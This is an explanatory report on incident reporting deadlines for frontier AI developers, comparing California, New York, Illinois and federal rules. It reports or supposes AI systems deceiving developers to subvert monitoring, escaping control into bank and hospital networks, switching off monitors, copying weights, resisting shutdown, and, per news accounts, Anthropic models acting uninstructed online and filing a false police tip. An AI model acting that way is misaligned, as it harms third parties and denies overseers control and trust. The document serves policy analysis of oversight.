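# Incident reporting deadlines for frontier AI developers

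## How an incident reporting deadline is built

An incident reporting deadline is the time by which the law requires a company to report an accident or failure to a government. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals in the United States already have reporting duties, and lawmakers in Europe and several US states have now extended such duties to the companies that train the most capable AI models. People usually quote the deadline as a single number, such as fifteen days or seventy-two hours, but it also depends on which event starts the count. A company with seventy-two hours can file later than a company with fifteen days if its count starts late enough.

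California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, usually gives developers fifteen days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them seventy-two hours. Illinois had approved a similar law, S.B. 315, by June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frameworks by the think tank CSIS. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Such duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) logged 105 records on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them confirmed that there was no rule.

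### Who reports, and what for

The duty to report falls on the frontier developer, a company that trains AI models above a legal threshold. California's SB 53 (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, sets that threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and the law covers a company as soon as it starts a training run of that size.

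An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI model or the security around it fails in a way that causes or could cause harm. The laws require developers to report only a small class of incidents, which California and New York call critical safety incidents and the EU calls serious incidents. Some of the most feared cases involve model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so exfiltration (the unauthorized copying of data or weights out of a company's systems) can give a stranger a dangerous model even if no one has been hurt yet.

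A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, but legislators mostly do not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's includes one kind of event that need not have harmed anybody, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

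California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its portal accepts confidential reports from both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

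Governments want incident reports for several reasons, some of which require faster reporting than others. The most urgent is emergency response. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that authorities need to hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, a report two weeks later would come too late for an emergency response. Reports can also warn other developers. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that sharing knowledge of failures and near misses lets other developers fix similar weaknesses in their own systems. Such warnings are most useful if they arrive before those developers have the same failure.

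Learning from incidents is slower, because investigators look for causes and patterns across many cases and need complete facts more than quick ones. California's office will publish an anonymized summary of incidents once a year, starting in January 2027, so it hardly matters for the summary whether a report took three days or thirteen.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. Mandatory reporting can still change behaviour. They cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requirements to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

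### Five moments on one timeline

Between an incident and the government's hearing of it lie several steps, and it helps to give each one a symbol.

1. Occurrence (t_o): the incident begins.
2. First alert (t_a): some signal of it reaches the company, perhaps from an automated monitor, perhaps from a customer or a journalist.
3. Discovery (t_d): the law now treats the company as knowing of the incident. Some laws speak of "becoming aware".
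4. Determination (t_s): the company decides that the incident meets the threshold for reporting.
5. Report (t_r): the company files.

Take an invented case, under a law that makes serious thefts of model weights reportable. An intruder copies the weights on 1 March. On 20 March a monitor flags strange outbound traffic, and on 22 March an engineer confirms from the logs that files left the building. The company decides on 26 March that the theft meets the legal threshold, and it files on 29 March. The total delay is the sum of the gaps:

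t_r − t_o = (t_a − t_o) + (t_d − t_a) + (t_s − t_d) + (t_r − t_s)

The 28 days divide into gaps of 19, 2, 4 and 3 days. A deadline that runs from discovery limits the last two gaps, which total seven days. One that runs from determination limits only the final three days. Only better monitoring can shorten the first 19 days, when nobody had noticed anything, because no deadline can make a company report what it doesn't know.

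AI incidents may go unnoticed for a long time. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts how a dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Even the March date was two months before any incident that a developer had disclosed. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers all production incidents, many of them presumably mundane outages, so it is weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss a developing catastrophe.

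A developer can discover an incident and determine that it meets the legal definition at the same time, as when a model's failure has plainly killed someone. Often, the definition depends on something the first evidence doesn't settle. California's provision on deceptive models applies only where the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk there means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A developer may learn from a log within the hour that a model switched off a monitor, but a team of researchers could need a week or more to work out whether the model was deceiving anyone or had merely hit a bug, and whether the behaviour points to danger on that scale.

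Checking whether a company met its deadline requires the date of the start event, which official forms don't always record clearly. The European Commission's template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission never formally defines those events. The "end" might be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. California's statute and New York's, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), list the date of the incident among the contents of a report, but not the date of discovery or of determination. The receiving offices may ask for more, and they probably should, because the incident's date alone can't show whether a report was late.

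### Three forms of deadline

The reporting clock is the period between the start event and the latest permitted time of the report. Write D for the time the company has to file. The simplest rule counts it from discovery:

t_r ≤ t_d + D

Here the company must fit everything into D: finding out what happened, judging how serious it is, and writing the report. The alternative is to start counting only when the judgement is finished:

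t_r ≤ t_s + D

This is a significance-gated clock, meaning one that allows time after discovery to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report. It spares the company from filing on a guess. It also lets the company decide when its own deadline begins, since a judgement that never ends never starts the clock. A third form keeps the time to judge but caps it at an evaluation period E:

t_r ≤ min(t_s, t_d + E) + D

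The term "min" gives the earlier of the determination and the end of the evaluation period. The latest possible due date, t_d + E + D, applies even if the company has not finished its judgement. A company that decides within E that the event falls below the threshold owes no report, so this date applies only to events it has neither confirmed nor cleared by the end of E.

Suppose E is ten days, D is three days, and discovery is day 0. The company might judge the incident reportable on day 4, as in the invented theft, or it might never reach a judgement.

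| Form of deadline | Due if judged on day 4 | Due if never judged |
|---|---|---|
| From discovery | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| From determination | Day 7 | No due date |
| From discovery, with a limited evaluation period | Day 7 | Day 13 |

Under the discovery rule, the report is due a day before the company knows whether it has to file one. The determination rule works well if the company decides promptly whether a report is required, but fails completely if it doesn't. The capped version keeps the prompt company's deadline at day 7 and still requires the slow company to file by day 13.

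The first two forms are extreme cases of the third. The capped rule becomes the discovery rule when E is zero and the determination rule when E has no limit. A legislator choosing among the forms is therefore choosing how many days to allow for judgement.

Another option is to lengthen D in the discovery rule, say to thirteen days, and let the company divide the time as it likes. California's fifteen-day deadline works roughly this way. But a company that decides on day 4 that an incident is reportable can then wait until the deadline to report it, whereas the capped rule would have required the report by day 7.

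New York's law has another way to address the problem of a developer that never finishes deciding whether an incident has occurred. The clock can start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reasonable belief requires facts that make an incident likely, but not confirmation. This removes the incentive to delay a formal decision, though the parties can still dispute afterwards which facts were sufficient and when the developer had them.

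### Late reports and needless ones

A reporting rule can let serious incidents reach the government late, or it can send the government many reports that turn out to be trivial or mistaken. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and some made-up numbers illustrate how large that increase can be.

Say a developer discovers 100 suspicious events a year, four of them serious. Its analysts settle half of each kind within three days and the rest by day 10, and the company reports whatever it can't rule out in time. If reports are due three days after discovery, it files 52, two on confirmed incidents and 50 on unsettled events. The regulator hears about all four serious incidents by day 3, but also receives 48 reports of events that weren't serious. If the developer instead has ten days to judge an event and three more to file, the regulator receives only the four serious reports, but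 two of them may arrive as late as day 13. Which deadline is better depends on what the regulator could have done in the extra ten days, and on whether it could have found the four serious incidents among the 52 reports.

Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad reporting criteria would give agencies so many low-priority reports that real threats become harder to spot. They want mandatory reporting to begin with a narrow set of severe events, with the rest reported voluntarily. California's expert working group also worried about whether the state would have the resources to monitor the reports, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Public bodies in this field are small. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024.

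Including near misses would add many more reports. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Some researchers nonetheless want developers to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look insignificant individually can add up to something severe. That is a good reason to collect near misses but a much weaker reason to collect them within three days, since the benefit comes from learning, which can wait for a monthly or quarterly batch.

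Giving a company time to judge whether an incident must be reported delays the report and also gives the company discretion, which companies have used badly. Wei and Heim recount that when US road-safety officials were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the very issues the officials had identified. Where state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. An evaluation period limits how long a company can spend on such reasoning, but the company can still reach a convenient answer early in the period.

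The most promising way to ease the trade-off is to keep the early report short. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe AI incidents a company should report shortly after discovery and add details and investigative results later. The first notice is then a provisional report, filed before the facts are settled. California and New York both let developers amend a report after filing, and the European Commission's template leaves definitive root causes to the final report. In the made-up example, the developer under the three-day rule would send fifty short notices instead of fifty full reports and could withdraw most of them within a week, though the regulator would still have to read them. How much a first notice should contain is unsettled, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers.

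## Reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words but set different deadlines for reporting one. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The shared definition probably affects how early a state learns of a problem more than the difference in deadlines does, because most of the definition applies only after a death or an injury.

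### What counts as a critical safety incident

California enacted the definition first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full list, which has four entries:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes, and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
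4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form, as well as a fall in a company's share price.

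Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a bank's network and does $40 million of damage. Loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the agent hid its actions from its developer, the developer would have to report the deception only if it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and two competent teams could disagree about whether it did. The developer most likely wouldn't have to report the incident to any of the three states. It also wouldn't have to report stolen weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them.

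The clause on loss of control sets no minimum for injury, so developers must report an escaped agent that breaks one person's wrist, but usually not one that destroys $900 million of property.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader version of the definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property. That version helps determine which employees the law protects from retaliation, but it doesn't affect the company's reporting duty. California's legislators evidently had the broader wording available and didn't use it for the reports.

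### California's 15 days

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, within 15 days of "discovering" it. The act defines other ordinary words, such as "property" and "deploy", but not "discovering", which has at least two defensible readings.

On the stricter reading, a developer discovers an incident when it learns of the event, even if it has not yet recognised that the event fits the legal category. On the looser reading, the developer must discover a *critical safety incident*, which it does only when it knows that the facts meet the definition. California's deadline would then start only after the developer had judged that the event qualified, and the act sets no limit on how long that judgement may take. The stricter reading better fits the legislature's stated wish for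 prompt notice, but a company's lawyers could plausibly argue for the looser one from the text.

A developer must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it learns that the incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must notify an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be Cal OES.

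The emergency clause has a gap because it covers an imminent risk only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If an agent is loose in a hospital's network but has hurt nobody so far, the clause doesn't clearly require the developer to alert anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. The developer would presumably alert someone anyway, and other laws may require it to.

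The report can be very short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require a root cause or a count of the people affected. An engineer and a lawyer could write the report in an afternoon, so the 15 days are mostly time for working out what happened and whether it qualifies.

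Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

A large frontier developer that fails to report as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also sets no daily charge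 for lateness, so the same cap applies whether a report is a day late or never filed.

### From 72 hours to 15 days

SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer learned of a safety incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report recommended incident reporting among other measures. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which recounts this history, calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

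SB 53 also changed in the legislature. In July 2025, the bill required reports to go to the Attorney General and defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025). In a later Assembly analysis, the death threshold was 50 and the reports went to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Attorney General, who can sue over the reports, would therefore no longer receive them directly, though Cal OES may forward them.

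The main argument for a gentler law was that it was meant to gather information. The July analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* traces the bill to a state policy blueprint that favored gathering evidence and standardizing disclosures over prescribing controls. If the state mainly wants evidence, it loses little by waiting 15 days. Some safety advocates evidently found the result acceptable, since the California Legislature's bill analysis *Artificial intelligence models* names Encode and the Secure AI Project among the sponsors.

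The argument for a 72-hour deadline is that some incidents are emergencies, and the text of SB 53 supports it. The legislature found that reporting would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The 24-hour duty serves part of that purpose, but it applies only when someone is in imminent physical danger. A model that has learned to deceive its developer may be an urgent problem even when nobody is in such danger.

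The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* later adopted a shortened version of the same finding, in which reporting enables the government only to "monitor effectively". New York therefore has a shorter deadline than California but a less urgent stated purpose. Legislative findings are often boilerplate, so they are weak evidence of intent, but the mismatch does suggest that neither legislature based its deadline on its stated purpose.

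### New York kept the deadline and narrowed the definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a reporting duty much like SB 1047's. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that version required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of obtaining enough information to reasonably believe it had occurred. A safety incident was an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet occurred. The National Law Review lists the theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls among the qualifying events.

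Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act copies California's four kinds of incident word for word. It keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, which was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

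Hochul said that the law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark", while Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, said that it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". Both statements appear in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of the governor's announcement. The law's deadline does go beyond California's, but its definition of an incident follows California's. For early warning, the wider definition in the original text was probably more valuable than the shorter deadline. A 72-hour deadline that starts with an injury can expire months after the failure that led to it, whereas under the original text the failure alone could have started the count.

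### When New York's 72 hours begin

Published summaries give at least three different start events for New York's deadline. According to the governor's announcement, developers must report within 72 hours "of determining that an incident occurred". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her signing memo, which also refers to a determination. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that the deadline in the announcement runs from *learning* that an incident occurred. JD Supra's account adds reasonable belief because it describes the earlier text.

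Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law, as the State Senate publishes it, requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The signing memo is therefore a poor guide to the current law. It also mentioned letting developers describe the limits of their knowledge when an outsider had modified the model, but the final reporting section has no such provision.

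The "or" between the two start events leaves some room for an inventive lawyer. Taken literally, a developer might claim to comply by filing within 72 hours of *either* event, and so wait for its own determination. But then the words about reasonable belief would do nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The sensible reading takes whichever event comes first. If t_b is the moment when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief, and t_s is the determination, the report is due by:

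t_r ≤ min(t_b, t_s) + 72 hours

A company will rarely determine that an incident has occurred before it has good reason to believe so, so the date on which it has that reason (t_b) usually sets the deadline. The determination is still useful as evidence, because an Attorney General can prove the date of a signed memo much more easily than the date on which a group of engineers collectively knew enough to believe it.

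The state's new AI office repeats both start events on its website, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), but that doesn't settle which one governs when they differ. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide, advises companies to consider during an investigation whether they have reached reasonable belief, and not to assume they can wait for confirmation. It also tells them to record when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they made each reporting decision. This is good advice, and an enforcer would want those records.

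New York copied California's 24-hour emergency duty, including an ambiguity in it. In both states, the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the emergency one, which could suggest that a developer who has called the police needn't also file with the state. According to Infobae, New York's office says the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report.

### Illinois uses reasonable belief alone

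Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has the simplest start event of the three. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer has 72 hours from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. A determination plays no part:

t_r ≤ t_b + 72 hours

In practice this should give nearly the same due dates as New York's rule, without the dispute over the word "or". Neither state defines reasonable belief, so it remains unclear whether a monitor's alert is enough, or whether one engineer's suspicion counts as the company's.

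The Illinois reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The reporting section of the Illinois act has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date 1 January 2028 before a list of duties that includes incident reporting, but in the act that date applies to the published safety frameworks and the independent audits.

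Illinois reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a developer that reports an incident gives the facts directly to its potential opponent in court. New York's office need only consider forwarding reports to that state's Attorney General. The Illinois arrangement makes enforcement easier but candour somewhat less attractive, although both states exempt the reports from public records requests. Illinois also has the 24-hour emergency duty, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, interprets as requiring a separate notice in addition to the 72-hour report.

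### One incident under three laws

The deadlines can fall far apart, as a hypothetical case shows. On 1 June 2027, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and gets into a hospital's network. The developer notices on 3 June and shuts the agent down. On 10 June, the hospital tells the developer that a patient was injured when equipment failed between 1 and 3 June. By 12 June, the logs indicate that the agent probably caused the failure. On 20 June, the developer completes its review and concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

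In Illinois, the report is due on 15 June because the developer had a reasonable belief on 12 June. New York's deadline is the same day, or 23 June if the developer could somehow insist on waiting for its determination. California's deadline is 18 June if "discovering" means learning of the event, which happened on 3 June, and 5 July if it means knowing that the definition applied. California does not define "discovering", and the two readings give deadlines 17 days apart, which is longer than the 15-day reporting period.

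If the patient had not been injured, the developer would probably not have to report the incident in any of the three states, even though its agent had been inside a hospital's systems for two days.

From 2027 most companies will follow New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which is nearly unavoidable for a commercial chatbot. A developer that has told New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. The law allows it to wait, though, and California would then depend on New York's office, which can choose whether to pass reports to other governments. All three acts also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state has designated the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. Only New York requires developers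 to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time as they file it.

### Offices, penalties and public figures in late 2026

New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through it by 1 January 2027. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, but the statute does not require the state's new DIGIT office (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) to review their reports, only those from developers. In September 2026, the local radio station WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* that Marc Gilman had been appointed as DIGIT's first full-time employee and that other state staff were already working on the law. DIGIT can make rules, and it could make one to settle which of New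 York's start events prevails.

New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's guide. In New York and Illinois, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement, which covers who owns the company, but there is no daily charge for an overdue incident report. Neither state can enforce its reporting deadline before January 2027.

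Large developers may still have to report some of what the definition leaves out, but on a slower schedule. They must send each state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. New York's guidance sets the filing date at 30 days after the end of the quarter. A company that identifies a danger in early January could therefore wait until the end of April to tell the state, and would have to do so only if it had written an assessment of the danger.

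Cal OES must produce annual public summaries from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028, while Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The early counts may be close to zero because few companies train models above the threshold and few events meet the definition of an incident. It will be hard to tell from such low counts whether little went wrong or most of what went wrong didn't have to be reported. The New York and Illinois reports must also recommend any changes the law needs, which could include changes to the definition. California's Department of Technology reviews each year which models and developers the law covers, but not which incidents they must report.

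| Law | Start event | Deadline | Urgent notice | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Discovering" the incident, undefined | 15 days | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Death or injury for weight theft and loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for a materialized catastrophic risk; none for deception |
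| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief, most sensibly whichever comes first | 72 hours | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Same as California | Same as California |

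## US federal demands and bills on incident reporting

No federal law yet sets a deadline for frontier developers to report AI incidents as such. The federal government has so far produced a White House demand, a voluntary guide from three agencies and several competing bills, with deadlines ranging from "immediately" to 15 days. The length of the deadline is again a poor guide to how early the government would learn of a problem. A House bill with a seven-day deadline could bring in some reports sooner than New York's 72-hour law, because the bill doesn't require that someone has already been hurt.

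### The White House demand

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate his administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. Within a week, after Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had acted without instructions on outside websites, the Force issued demands to the whole industry. Its main demand was that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force called notification a national security duty and said that it would not tolerate late reports, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał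 wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*).

The demand has little legal force of its own. A White House statement is neither a statute nor an agency regulation, so a company would not break the law merely by disclosing an incident later than demanded. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying a report from the news site Axios, notes that the Force named no penalty and no way of checking compliance.

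Even without a statute, a company that wants the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to report incidents promptly, because the administration can still create difficulties for companies that don't. The Commerce Department used an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called embarrassing (Mandiner, *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026, a Hungarian news report). In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a proposed licensing scheme as in effect formalizing what the administration already did.

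"Immediately" leaves roughly no time to file, but the Force didn't say which event to count from. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. That report was more than two months late if counted from the tip, but perhaps only a week or two late if counted from detection. A company could have met a deadline counted from the tip only by noticing the tip at once.

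The demand also sets no threshold. In the made-up example of a developer with 100 suspicious events a year, four of them serious, following the demand literally would mean filing 100 reports, 96 of them about events that weren't serious. Developers are unlikely to do that. They will presumably judge each event first and report "immediately" once they decide it was an incident. The demand would then work as a determination rule with no time limit on the judgement, which is the most lenient of the three forms of deadline.

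### A reporting process without a deadline

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Clayton said on 17 October that the process should be timely and comprehensive, and he cited the Anthropic incidents as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

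The Super Intelligence Force can only make recommendations, and it has 120 days to send them to the president (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from the Force's creation, that period ends on 1 February 2027. If the Force recommends a mandatory reporting rule, Congress or an agency with the legal power to issue the rule would still have to enact it.

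On 3 December, the Force met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the controls should meet minimum standards and a board committee should have met to review compliance.

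None of those dates is a deadline for reporting an incident, but they may affect how soon the government learns of one, because the promised controls include monitoring to ensure that models don't enter outside systems in unexpected ways. Better monitoring would shorten the time before a company's first alert, which was by far the longest part of the delay in the Philadelphia case.

### The agencies' guide to control incidents

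A voluntary document gives the clearest federal account of what a developer should report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It sets out ten practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes all ten.

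The guide's central term is "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). It means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The operator's limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection attack), the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

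An event is a control incident when the AI is its source, as when an agent copies model weights to an outside server without being told to. If someone steals the weights over the internet, the company's system is the target, and the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. A control incident needn't involve hacking. The guide's examples include operating physical machinery without authorization, contacting outsiders and making unauthorized payments.

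Unlike most of the state definition, the federal one doesn't require harm. Hoefer points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The case of the agent that does $40 million of damage to a bank probably falls outside the state laws, but it would plainly be a control incident if nobody had instructed the agent to break in.

The guide also defines an "SI control near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A developer must still judge whether an agent's actions were "significant", which could take days. But because it can send information about incidents and near misses to the same offices, it can report before it knows which of the two it has found.

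The guide asks companies to first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It then asks them to voluntarily report AI-specific details to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these reports to list the systems the agent got into and explain what it did without permission and why. The guide also asks companies to notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach another target.

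Under the guide, companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review gives no figure in hours or days for any of the ten practices. The guide also calls for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators could reconstruct an agent's actions. Such logs would be good evidence of when an incident happened, but less helpful for dating its discovery, which depends on what staff knew.

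A company that reports candidly also takes a risk. Hoefer observes that a good report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, which is just what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The guide doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Because of this privilege, National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations. That may protect the company, but it could easily delay the first notice.

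National Law Review expects the ten voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give them some weight in lawsuits. NIST plans to study what information AI incident reports need, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. If they are right, even a 24-hour notice will often arrive after the event is over, and its main use will be to warn other companies.

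### Seven days in Moran's bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity to the department within seven days of discovering it.

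The list of what they would report is long. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries Moran's announcement, includes:

- models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them;
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own;
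- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

None of these entries requires an injury, so a theft of weights is reportable as soon as the developer discovers it.

In the hospital case from the state laws, New York's report is due on 15 June 2027, three days after the developer links its escaped agent to a patient's injury. Under Moran's bill, the escape itself would probably qualify as an attempt to evade oversight, which the developer would have to report even if nobody had been harmed. The developer noticed the escape on 3 June, so if that counts as discovery, the report would be due on 10 June, five days before New York's.

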